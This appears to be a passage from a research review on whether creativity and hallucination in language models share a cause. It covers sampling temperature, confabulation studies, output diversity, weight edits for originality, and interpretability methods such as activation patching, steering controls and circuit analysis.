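Akarlar then copied internal activity between runs of the same prompt, using eight prompts and three trials of each. Activity from a false run made a correct run false in up to 21 of 24 trials, while activity from a correct run corrected a false run in at most eight of 24. Akarlar concludes that a false answer is like a basin, easy to enter and hard to leave.

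The asymmetry may have a simpler cause. Fresh completions of these eight prompts were correct only 10.4% of the time, so the correct runs were already unusual, and almost any disturbance might have returned them to the model's usual answer. Akarlar used unrelated activity as a control on false runs but reports no such control for correct ones.

The evidence that correction requires patching several tokens is also weak. At layer 20, the correction rate rose from 12.5% with one token patched to 33.3% with four. But the same one-token patch succeeded 20.8% and 29.2% of the time in the study's other two sweeps, so much of the apparent rise could be chance. Akarlar describes the search for the best layer as exploratory and calls for at least 100 trials per condition.

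The study gives more convincing evidence about how prompts differ. For nine of them, all 20 completions were false. Eight of the nine concerned invented things, such as a "Treaty of Borgovia", and the other assumed that Shakespeare wrote *Don Quixote*. Sampling had little to do with the error about the treaty, although it determined the answer about Myanmar. A simple classifier predicted a prompt's error rate from the model's activity before the first draw, with a correlation of 0.776. The correlation disappeared within the group of prompts about invented things and within the group with false premises, so the classifier had mainly learned to recognise the type of question.

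### Confident errors without a random draw

Errors under greedy decoding are the hardest to explain by sampling, because greedy decoding involves no unlikely draws. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors on questions whose answers the model knew. They kept questions that a model answered correctly both under greedy decoding and in five random samples, then asked them again in different settings. In one, a child asked for help with a school project. In another, a student named Bob was taking a test that he only needed to pass.

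Some of the answers became wrong, and the model was often confident in them. Simhi and colleagues chose the certainty threshold that best separated correct answers from errors, and between 10% and 40% of the errors were above it. The first token of the answer had a probability of at least 0.5 in about a fifth of Mistral's errors, and at least 0.9 in about a fifth of the errors from the version trained to follow instructions.

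The two settings produced many of the same confident errors, so these errors were not random noise. For Mistral, 28% of the questions with a confident error in either setting had one in both, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors. The percentages are shares of errors, not of all answers. The setting with Bob also encourages guessing and contains deliberate spelling mistakes, so the model might have given some wrong answers because it was imitating a weak student.

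Lowering the temperature makes such errors more frequent. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the wrong token has a probability of 90% and the correct one 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong token's probability rises to about 99%. At a temperature of 2, it falls to 75%, which makes the correct token more than twice as likely as at a temperature of 1. Sampling an unlikely token, which can cause errors, can therefore also prevent them.

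### Confabulations and semantic illusions

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort errors by whether the model ever gets the answer right. They ask the same question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five decoding settings, including greedy decoding. If any combination produces the correct answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The term comes from psychology, where people who know that Noah built the ark still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard. If every combination fails and no response expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation.

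They ran the test on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using factual questions. The table gives the share of errors of each type, with and without an instruction allowing the model to reply "I don't know".

| Type of error | Answers only (%) | "I don't know" allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62 | 64 |
| Confabulation | 36 | 4 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2 | 32 |

No tested change in sampling would have corrected the confabulations. When an instruction allowed the model to admit doubt, it did so in most of these cases, which fits the earlier account of facts that a model never properly learned.

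Sampling could play a larger role in semantic illusions, but Kim and colleagues' data suggest that wording matters more. When they changed only the decoding settings, Llama produced identical text only 34% of the time, but its errors were labeled as the same type 85% of the time.

The labels depend on how many paraphrases the researchers test. Testing more can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so 36% is an upper limit on the share of errors that no rewording would fix. One correct answer is also weak evidence that a model knows the fact. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of paraphrases and Llama on 13%, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

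Still, the distinction predicts which remedies work. Methods that find and correct errors using a model's uncertainty fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information fixed about 20% of confabulations.

### Why a higher temperature adds little variety

Users often raise the temperature to get more original text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured the effect on tasks where they could list every valid answer. They defined validity as the total probability the model gives to valid answers, and diversity as the share of valid answers it effectively uses. A model that divides its probability evenly among five of ten valid answers has a diversity of 0.5.

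In one task, a model had to write random digits, so every sequence of the right length was valid. At the usual temperature, a few sequences were far more likely than the rest. Raising the temperature spread the probability among more sequences, but even more of it went to outputs that weren't digits. This conflict between variety and validity grew worse as the sequence grew from two digits to four.

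Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that such losses multiply, assuming that each token in the ranking is less likely than the one above it by a fixed factor. To be almost certain of a valid token, the model must then nearly always choose the top-ranked one. If a position has two or more valid options, the model effectively uses at most half of them. Over ten such positions, it effectively uses at most about one in 1,000 of the valid combinations.

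The cutoff rules add a difficulty even when the model ranks the tokens correctly. When the task was to name a random US state, the model ranked all the valid tokens above the others. A cutoff set to the number of valid tokens gave perfect validity and diversity, but the standard rules don't have access to this number. Commercial models have the same problem with simple random choices. For example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

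### Metaphors for time

Similar repetition occurs across models from different companies. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. They converted the answers into vectors that represent meaning and plotted them in two dimensions. The answers formed two main clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

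They also tested each model on 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. With min-p sampling at a temperature of 2, 61% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the finding of two clusters. They obtained 2,150 of the original study's metaphors, from 43 open models, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. The rest made many different comparisons, each of them rare. A river appeared in 80.5% of new answers from 15 more recent models.

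The models therefore concentrated on one idea even more than "two clusters" suggests. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues tested. The similarity scores also exaggerate the repetition. Two responses to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ, and 20–32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the exaggeration explains only part of their similarity.

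Neither study compared the models with people, who have likened time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of the responses they received.

Prompting the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

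### How post-training narrows the range

One cause of this concentration is post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu, who compared models at successive stages. Training on example answers preserved diversity, while training on people's preferences between answers reduced it. Afterwards, for 40–79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness, a model's repeated answers all had the same meaning. This narrowing may be an improvement for factual questions, but it is a drawback in fiction.

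Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute the loss to typicality bias, the tendency of the people who rate answers to prefer familiar text. A standard model of preference training shows how this could work. Suppose raters score an answer *y* by its merit *r*(*y*) plus a bonus for familiarity, α log *p*₀(*y*), where *p*₀ is the model's probability before this training. Training then raises the expected score, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to where it started. The best solution is

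$$p(y)\propto p_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

If several answers have equal merit, the familiar ones gain probability at the expense of the others. With α equal to β, three metaphors with starting probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% end at 78%, 20% and 2%. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature over whole answers instead of single tokens. Raising the token temperature doesn't simply reverse the effect, because it also makes every choice of spelling and grammar more random.

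Raters' taste may cause narrow habits, but a model can also acquire them from its training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and men named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Verbalized sampling, the remedy proposed by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, changes only the request. VentureBeat gives the wording as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." A typical list of five jokes contains different ones, even if the most typical single joke is always the same. In creative writing, Zhang, Yu and colleagues report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as with a direct request, without a loss of factual accuracy.

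The probabilities may not be what makes verbalized sampling useful. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain request for many answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possibilities with GPT-4o, while the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Much of the benefit probably comes from having the earlier answers in the text, which helps the model avoid repeating them.

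### How much loose sampling explains

The mathematics results for Mistral 7B give a rough estimate of how many errors come from sampling unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 0.7, the model got about 70% of the problems wrong. Raising the temperature to 1 increased this to 82%, and top-p sampling at that temperature brought it back to 72%. Unlikely tokens therefore caused a noticeable share of the errors, but most errors remained under tighter sampling. This was a weak model writing long solutions, so the proportions would differ for a strong model or a one-word answer.

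Sampling matters most when the model gives substantial probability to both a correct and a false answer, as with the capital of Myanmar. It explains little when the false answer has most of the probability or when the model has no correct answer to sample.

Random sampling explains why one prompt gives different creative outputs, but not where the ideas come from. It isn't necessary for novelty, since Nagarajan and colleagues' models produced new outputs under greedy decoding when the input contained a random seed. Sampling can produce a rare idea only if the trained model assigns it some probability. About one in ten of the 2,150 metaphors for time had no river. Drawing more answers would yield more of these, but sampling depends only on how probable a metaphor is, so someone still has to pick out the good ones.

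## Whether creativity and error rise and fall together

Looser sampling makes a language model's text more varied but less accurate, and image models that build pictures as patch mosaics produce new garments but also extra sleeves. These observations support the shared-cause hypothesis, that creativity and error come from the same mechanism. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the mechanisms behind original, human-like text "are the same mechanisms that produce plausible but false content". If this is right, weakening the mechanism to reduce errors should also make a model less creative. Under the separable-cause hypothesis, some interventions should reduce errors without reducing creativity, or increase creativity without adding errors.

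When creativity and error change in the same direction, this is weak evidence that they share a cause. An edit that makes a model more original and less accurate may have disrupted the model in general, since odd outputs tend to be both unusual and wrong. A clear case of one changing without the other is harder to explain by general disruption. This happened in image models, where sharpening the score reduced illegal chess positions while increasing the share that were legal and new. The evidence is less clear for language models, where hallucination here means a false statement or a wrong answer.

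### Three methods that reduce errors

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected methods that reduce hallucination to suppress creativity too. They tested three.

In Chain-of-Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and then revises the draft. Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt, in this case coding tutorials, software documentation and existing programs.

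DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) compares the model's final prediction with the prediction it would make if it stopped at an earlier layer. It favours tokens whose probability grows from the earlier layer to the last. Suppose the early layer gives Seattle a probability of 20% and Olympia 2% as the capital of Washington state, while the last layer gives them 50% and 40%. Seattle's probability has grown 2.5-fold and Olympia's 20-fold, so DoLa makes Olympia eight times as likely as Seattle.

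The researchers measured convergent creativity, which means solving a problem within its limits, and divergent creativity, which means producing different or unusual ideas. One benchmark, NeoCoder, contains 199 programming problems with up to five restrictions on techniques. Its convergent score is the share of programs that work and obey the restrictions. Its divergent score is the share of a program's techniques that appear in none of about 30 human solutions. In the other benchmark, CS4, models write stories that must meet up to 39 requirements. Its convergent score is based on coherence and the share of requirements met, and its divergent score is based on how rarely phrases repeat.

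The table shows the approximate change in divergent creativity, as a percentage of each model's original score.

| Model | Verification, programs | DoLa, programs | Retrieval, programs | Verification, stories | DoLa, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | up to +12.5 | −2.5 to −1 | −3 to +1.5 | +5 to +8 | −8 |
| Llama 8B | +2 to +4 | −1 to −0.5 | −5 to 0 | +5 to +8 | −3 to −2 |
| Mistral 7B | −3 to +2 | −2.5 to +3 | −2.5 to +2.5 | +2 | −3 to −2 |
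| Qwen-Coder 7B | +2 to +4 | −1 to −0.5 | −0.5 to +1.5 | not tested | not tested |

These changes are small. If 20% of a program's techniques were new, a 4% increase would raise that to 20.8%. Still, Chain-of-Verification mostly raised divergent creativity and DoLa mostly lowered it, while retrieval had no consistent effect. Convergent creativity hardly changed with any method.

If one factor controlled both creativity and error, every method that reduced errors would change creativity in the same direction. The methods' opposite effects on creativity therefore count against a single factor, provided that each method did reduce errors in these tests. Banerjee and colleagues didn't measure hallucination separately, and their results give some reason to doubt that errors fell. A program has to work to count towards the convergent score, so fewer errors should have raised that score, but it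 barely changed. The results better support the narrower claim that the novelty of a model's programs can change while the share of acceptable ones stays about the same.

Even that depends on how the benchmark counts novelty. The divergent score includes programs that fail, so a strange technique in a broken program counts as much as one in a working program. The story measure has a similar weakness, since random words would rarely repeat a phrase and so would count as novel.

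DoLa may also reduce variety for a reason unrelated to factual accuracy. It applies a min-p cutoff, whereas the unmodified models sampled from all tokens.

Banerjee and colleagues suspected that the contrast between layers was responsible instead. They trained simple classifiers on the activity of attention heads to predict whether a program would score high on divergent creativity, and the classifiers worked best on early layers. They then added a second adjustment to DoLa that strengthened the predictions of the five most informative layers and weakened those of the five least informative. This raised divergent creativity in Llama and Qwen-Coder without lowering convergent creativity. The layers had to be chosen separately for each model, because using classifiers trained on Llama's programs did not improve the programs Qwen-Coder wrote.

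It is unclear why checking an answer would make it more original. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the questions prompt the model to consider alternatives, but they didn't isolate the cause. The extra rewriting alone might have the same effect.

### Counting distinct correct answers

In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) report the most direct measurements in favour of a link between creativity and error. They asked four Llama models trivia questions that had at least three accepted answers, 50 times each. They also stopped the computation early at successive layers and recorded the answers the model would give at each. They measured hallucination as the share of wrong answers and creativity as the number of correct answers that differed in meaning.

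Both measures rose when the temperature went from 0.6 to 1. The researchers conclude that creativity always comes with hallucination. But these definitions would produce the same pattern in almost any random process. Suppose a model has three correct answers with probabilities of 80%, 5% and 5%, and gives a wrong answer the other 10% of the time. Fifty draws will contain an average of about 2.8 different correct answers. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to about 97.7%, 0.4%, 0.4% and 1.5%, and the average falls to about 1.3. Errors and "creativity" fall together because both depend on unlikely draws, regardless of where the answers came from.

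The scoring can also count an error as creativity. A response counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer, whatever else was in it. Two responses that name the right city and add different false details could therefore count as two creative answers.

The researchers also found that larger models were both more creative and more prone to hallucinate. But their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, belongs to the older Llama 2 family, while the models with one and eight billion belong to Llama 3, so the effects of size and model generation are hard to separate.

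To find the best layer, He and colleagues averaged accuracy with a rescaled creativity score. In the seven-billion-parameter model, stopping at layer 8 of 32 gave a consistently good balance between variety and accuracy at both temperatures and on two sets of questions. This balance therefore depends on more than temperature. But a large gain in variety can raise the average despite a smaller loss of accuracy, so a higher average doesn't prove that any layer improved both. The researchers acknowledge that their definition of creativity is narrow and leaves out originality in open-ended tasks.

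### What the mathematics of coverage implies

Some learning theorists study the link between creativity and error by asking how much of the range of valid outputs a generator can cover without making errors. They represent all valid outputs as a "language", an infinite set of strings. The generator is given a list of possible languages and examples from the true one, and any output outside the true language is a hallucination.

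Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that for most lists of languages, a broad class of generators, including models that predict one token at a time, can't eventually cover every unseen valid string while avoiding every invalid one. For example, suppose the valid outputs are either all whole numbers or all whole numbers except one. If 7 hasn't appeared, it may be the exception or may just not have come up yet, so a generator risks an error by including it and risks missing a valid output by leaving it out. More examples resolve this only if 7 appears, and there are always larger numbers that haven't appeared.

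One negative example removes the difficulty, because a generator told that 7 is invalid knows the language exactly. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with negative examples, full coverage without errors is possible for any countable list of languages. The conflict in their theorem therefore comes from learning only from valid examples. They suggest that feedback after initial training could supply the missing information about which outputs are invalid.

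The result changes if the generator doesn't have to cover the whole language. Kleinberg and Wei showed that, for any countable list of candidate languages, a generator can eventually stop making errors and still produce half of the language. No generator can guarantee more than half, because the other half may appear among the examples first. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) adds deadlines, so that simpler or more plausible strings must appear earlier. For some lists, a generator that eventually stops making errors then produces almost none of the language on time. The examples can fit a smaller language for a long time, and a generator that avoids errors by staying within that language misses the deadlines for the rest.

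Allowing a few errors solves this problem. Suppose the string ranked *i* is due by step *i*². The generator can again produce half the language on time, even if its error rate shrinks to zero, as long as the rate shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt t$ after *t* steps. If it shrinks faster, timely coverage can fall to zero. Error and breadth are therefore linked here, although the necessary share of errors becomes negligible.

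*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) constructs other collections of languages in which the limits on error and coverage are independent, so there is no trade-off between them. In one, the generator can't guarantee an error rate below 10% at any level of coverage, or coverage above 30% at any error rate. These collections are uncountable and were designed for the proof, so they don't describe English or mathematics, but they show that tolerating more hallucination doesn't always increase breadth. Breadth is also only part of creativity, since a dull valid string adds as much to breadth as a brilliant one.

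### Editing weights to raise originality

A different test starts from creativity and measures what happens to accuracy. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, changed the weights of six open models with between three and 14 billion parameters. They ran each model on creative instructions such as "Surprise me" and on plain ones such as "Be precise". For each set of prompts, they scored the weight that connects input *j* to output *i* by

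$$S_{ij}=\sum |W_{ij}|\,\lVert x_j\rVert$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight, $x_j$ is the activity it multiplies, and the sum runs over all tokens in the prompts. A large weight on a very active input scores high. The researchers took the top-scoring weights for the creative prompts, removed any that also scored high for the plain prompts, and multiplied the rest by 1 + α. With α at 0.5, for example, a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.3. The method needs no further training and no examples of creative answers.

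They first used the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns as different in meaning as possible. The score is the average distance between the words' vectors, so "cat, thimble, justice" scores higher than "cat, dog, hamster". The edited models averaged the 94th percentile of human scores, compared with the 88th for prompting alone. Activation steering did almost exactly as well as the edits, but finding the steering direction required scored answers. A version that used only the prompts did no better than prompting.

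On longer answers, the edits improved several ratings of creativity, but activation steering didn't reliably improve them. In a study with 720 raters, the models suggested new uses for common objects and designed game-show challenges. The edits raised originality by an average of 0.36 standard deviations for the objects and 0.40 for the challenges. At 0.36, an answer from the edited model would be rated more original than one from the unedited model about 60% of the time. Surprise rose by 0.43 for the objects, and overall creativity by 0.24 for the challenges. Each comparison used only 20 answers from each version of a model, so the results may depend partly on which answers the researchers happened to sample.

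The suggested uses also became less useful. One of the top-rated answers proposed making a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out the pages and gluing in strips of wood. Raters found it very original and surprising but not very useful, and no one tested whether it would work. Originality and usefulness were already negatively correlated (−0.49) in the unedited models. If creativity requires both novelty and value, the edits clearly raised only novelty.

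Schapiro and colleagues measured factual accuracy with 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The edits lowered accuracy by 3.13 percentage points on average. They then tried to protect factual knowledge by not editing any weight that scored high on MMLU questions. This halved the number of edited weights and slightly improved the word-distance scores, but accuracy fell by a further 0.71 points. They conclude that divergent thinking and factual reasoning can't be separated in the weights.

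That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Enlarging many weights could reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to creativity, and the researchers report no comparison with equally large edits to random weights. The protection may also have failed because the scoring formula poorly identifies which weights hold factual knowledge, a possibility the researchers partly acknowledge. Multiple-choice accuracy also isn't a direct measure of hallucination, because the model can't invent an answer or decline to give one.

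The experiment's result also differs from Banerjee and colleagues' finding about where creativity arises. In the experiment, editing roughly the last half of the layers produced the full improvement in word distance, whereas Banerjee and colleagues found that early layers best predicted novel programs. The results may differ because activity that predicts an outcome may not control it, or because choosing unrelated nouns may depend on different layers from choosing a programming technique.

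### What the creativity scores measure

The choice of test matters because a model can produce unrelated nouns without producing anything valuable. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) compared models' scores on word tests with their results on creative tasks, after taking general ability into account. The Divergent Association Task still predicted creative writing, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.68 on three benchmarks. No test predicted more than one kind of creativity. A higher word-distance score is some evidence of better fiction but little evidence of better scientific ideas. The study compared different models, so it doesn't show that raising one model's score would improve its stories.

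*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) proposes a version of the task that gives the model a cue word and scores its answers for both novelty and relevance. That would make it harder to score well with random words, but it wouldn't test whether a scientific hypothesis is true or a story is worth reading.

Automatic scores for scientific novelty are also unreliable. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026), language models consistently rated research questions written by other models as highly novel. Experts preferred questions based on the published papers, and many of the generated questions were narrow or close to their source. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses that models generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. Widely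 used novelty measures agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings.

Another weakness is that researchers usually measure creativity and hallucination on different outputs. A model might write original stories and give false answers about history, but that doesn't show that its original sentences are the false ones. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) uses a benchmark that scores each output for both. It pairs each kind of imagination with the error it risks, such as inventive code with calls to functions that don't exist. This design tests the link better, but a correlation across models still wouldn't show the cause, because stronger models may be both more creative and less prone to error.

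### Outputs that nobody can check yet

Some outputs that look false may be valuable. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that current tests discourage discovery by treating every departure from established knowledge as an error. It distinguishes factually inconsistent noise from new but structurally coherent ideas, and proposes rewarding the latter.

Coherence is a weak filter, however. When Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper by other researchers, the answer was coherent and plausible but false. A new hypothesis may be just as coherent and false. But an experiment could still support the hypothesis, whereas an unsupported claim about a settled fact, such as a paper's authorship, has little chance of becoming a discovery.

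Researchers can test the value of unchecked ideas by taking a model whose training data end before a discovery and comparing its proposals with concepts that scientists introduced later. A few matches would prove little, because a model that makes thousands of vague proposals will match something. The proposals would have to match later concepts more often than a simple alternative would, such as random pairs of concepts from the same field, and the researchers would also have to count the proposals that turned out wrong. Even a good result would show only that a model can approximate later ideas, since the people who developed those ideas also had to work out the details and find evidence.

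In poetry, an invented word can have value without any later confirmation. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026), a study of Greek verse written by language models, Claude 4.5 produced *θάρραμα*, which isn't a standard Greek word but combines the words for courage and dawn. It would be a fabrication in a dictionary entry, but in a poem it follows Greek sound patterns and readers can work out its meaning. GPT-4o produced almost no nonsense but also fewer such words, which is consistent with creativity and error sharing a cause, though the two models may differ in many other ways.

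### Selection after generation

The Greek example suggests that the same process can produce a mistake or a creative word, depending on who accepts it and for what purpose. *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (2024) similarly describes creative work with language models as a divergent phase that generates possibilities, followed by a convergent phase that assesses and refines them. On this view, creativity and error can share a cause during generation, yet the finished work can contain one without the other.

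How well creativity and error can be separated depends on how a model's outputs are selected. Suppose one in 100 of a model's ideas is both new and correct. Out of 10,000 ideas, a reviewer who accepts 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones would accept 90 good ideas and 495 bad ones, so about 85% of the accepted ideas would be bad. A checker that never accepts a bad idea would let no errors through, and if looser generation doubled the share of good ideas, it would accept twice as many of them without adding errors.

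Mathematics comes closest to this ideal because software can check a formal proof. The three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew in October had no formal proofs. But a proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is interesting, and most other fields have slower or less reliable ways to select good outputs. In *Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction*, Galitsky (2026) used explicit reasoning about constraints to find and repair flaws in proposed inventions. This increased the number that were feasible and non-trivial, but it is easier to show that an invention is feasible on paper than to show that a device works.

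Human selection can also remove novelty. In the study by Bao and colleagues, scientists were more willing to pursue probable, familiar hypotheses than novel ones. This preference may be sensible, since improbable hypotheses usually fail, but it could make the ideas that readers accept from a model both more accurate and less original.

Selection may also change what a model generates. In the Greek experiment, the rhyme checker apparently led capable models to invent words when ordinary vocabulary didn't fit. Chain-of-Verification also combines generation with selection. The model checks its draft and then revises it, so we can't tell from the final answer whether creativity and error had the same cause in the draft. Researchers could learn more by scoring the draft and the revision separately for novelty and accuracy. If the most original parts of the drafts were also the most often wrong,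 and revision removed only the wrong ones, the final answer could be more creative and more accurate even if creativity and error shared a cause during generation.

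## Testing an explanation by inspecting generation

A model can produce the same false statement because of a wrong association, attention to the wrong words, a failed check or an unlucky random draw. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher can find a change to one part of the process for which they predict different results, then make that change and run the process again.

### One false credit and four explanations

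In an invented example, a user pastes a note into the prompt: "Elena Marsh, the biochemist, opened the session. Tomas Reyes presented his paper 'Folding Under Pressure'." The user then asks the model to name a paper by Marsh, or to say it doesn't know one. Marsh is famous, so her name appears often in the training text. The model replies, "Elena Marsh wrote 'Folding Under Pressure'."

To make the run repeatable, the researcher first records the prompt, the settings and the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws. The researcher also records the probabilities of each drawn token and its main alternatives, the attention weights and the active features. Reusing the seed keeps the draws the same, so a change in the answer should come from the intervention. But after one token changes, the later draws apply to different text, so the researcher also compares error rates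 over many seeds.

Suppose the reply's first token, "Elena", had a probability of 65%, and "I", which would have begun "I don't know", had 30%. Suppose also that the first word of the false title had a probability of 70% after "Elena Marsh wrote". About 46% of new replies would then contain the error (0.65 × 0.70), so bad luck isn't needed to explain it. If "Elena" had a probability of only 5%, the error rate would be 3.5%. An unlucky first token would explain the error, even though the false title was the most likely continuation once the model had started to answer. The researcher therefore has to check every sampled token, including those before the title.

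The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Prompt reworded | Heads patched | "Can't answer" features strengthened | Answer redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False association | Error survives without the note, but this title disappears if the name changes | Heads that read the note matter little | Model refuses only after a strong push | Same false title usually returns |
| Misdirected attention | Error disappears without the note | Activity from a clearer note corrects the error | Model refuses only after a strong push | Same false title usually returns |
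| Failed check | Another famous name also gets a false title | Guess may change, but the model still guesses | Model refuses after a modest push | Model keeps guessing, often with different titles |
| Unlucky draw | Error is rare with any wording | Error rate stays low | Model also refuses when it would have been right | Most replies are correct or admit ignorance |

Removing the note from the prompt tests whether the note caused the error. Replacing Marsh with another famous scientist whose papers the model also never learned tests whether the error depends on Marsh in particular. An obscure name would be less useful because it would remove both the association and the familiarity.

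*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) turns the removal test into a formal measure. It removes one piece of information from the input, samples four new answers and counts how many still match the answer that the information supports. The information counts as influential if the original answer matched and few of the new ones do. The measure shows whether the answer depends on the information, not whether the model used it internally. If the model would have named Reyes's paper without the note, the note counts as having no influence, even if attention heads took information from it.

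Strengthening the "can't answer" features enough should make the model refuse regardless of what caused the error, so a refusal alone doesn't distinguish the explanations. It is more useful to measure how strong the features must be before the model refuses, and to compare that with the level they reach when the model declines to answer about an unknown person, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does by default.

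Suppose the researcher draws 100 replies under each condition and gets these invented results.

| Condition | Replies with a false title |
|---|---|
| No change | 46 |
| Note removed | 43 |
| Another famous name | 38, all with other titles |
| Heads that read the note patched | 45 |
| "Can't answer" features raised to their level for unknown names | 5 |
| Random direction of equal size added | 44 |

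With 100 replies per condition, differences of less than about 14 replies could easily be due to chance. The error is too common to be an unlucky draw, and neither the note nor the heads that read it make a clear difference. The results for the other famous name and the strengthened features both point to a failed check. But if nearly all the errors about Marsh name the same paper, an association probably determines which title the model guesses. To test this, the researcher could suppress the features for that title. If the model then credits Marsh with a different paper she didn't write, the failed check explains why the model guessed, while the association accounts for the title it gave originally.

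### Controls of equal size

The random direction in the last row is needed because any large enough push can change a model's output. The random push must be as long as the push it is compared with. For example, adding three perpendicular features at a strength of 500 each gives a vector of length 500 × √3, or about 866, so a random direction at a strength of 500 would be too weak.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, applied such a control to a small Qwen model. They had labelled three features based on the text that activated them most: philosophy of mind, an AI's disclaimers about itself, and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact. When they suppressed all three, a detector found placeholder text in place of ingredients or tools in 7 of 72 replies. Random directions that distorted the residual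 stream by the same amount caused this in 6 of 2,400 replies. The damage therefore depended on the direction of the distortion as well as its size.

The experiment also shows that a feature's label may not indicate everything the feature affects. The labels "philosophy of mind" and "wonder", for example, do not suggest that recipes depend on those features. The effect of the disclaimer feature also changed with steering strength, so a "can't answer" label needs to be tested at several strengths. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's replies to questions about itself contained a disclaimer. At a strength of 500, the model instead tended to write like a contemplative philosopher, though often incoherently, and at 1,000 the disclaimers disappeared.

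Researchers also need to check that an intervention produces the kind of error they want to explain, rather than the nonsense it often produced in the web-agent study. Standard tests, which look for loops and abnormal length, can miss such damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings where these tests detected no breakdown even though word variety had fallen to a third of normal.

### How reliable graphs and circuits are

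An attribution graph could suggest which features to test in the Marsh case, but it describes a simplified copy of the model. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and added correction terms for what those features missed. They kept the original attention patterns as fixed inputs, so a graph can show what information the attention heads delivered, but not why they attended to one name instead of another.

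The graph may also show a chain of effects that doesn't exist in the original model, a problem the researchers call mechanistic unfaithfulness. They therefore test each graph by intervening on the original model. Some of these tests can't fail, because the method holds activity in the earlier layers at the chosen values. The researchers give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

The graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, so the published cases can't show how common each cause is. For example, if failed checks produce simpler graphs than misdirected attention does, failed checks will be overrepresented among the successful cases.

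A circuit is a set of components that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested circuits in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each example, an automated method selected the 10% of components that mattered most. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples.

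They measured consistency as the share of each example's components that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they removed the task's own circuit, then removed the other tasks' circuits one at a time, and compared the losses in accuracy.

| Unit of the circuit | Median consistency | Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
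| Single neurons in feed-forward layers | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task. Removing such a circuit usually did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type, but it damaged performance on the other tasks about as much. Circuits made of neurons were specific, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next. Li and Subramani tried sparse autoencoder features in one model, and the results were similar to those for neurons.

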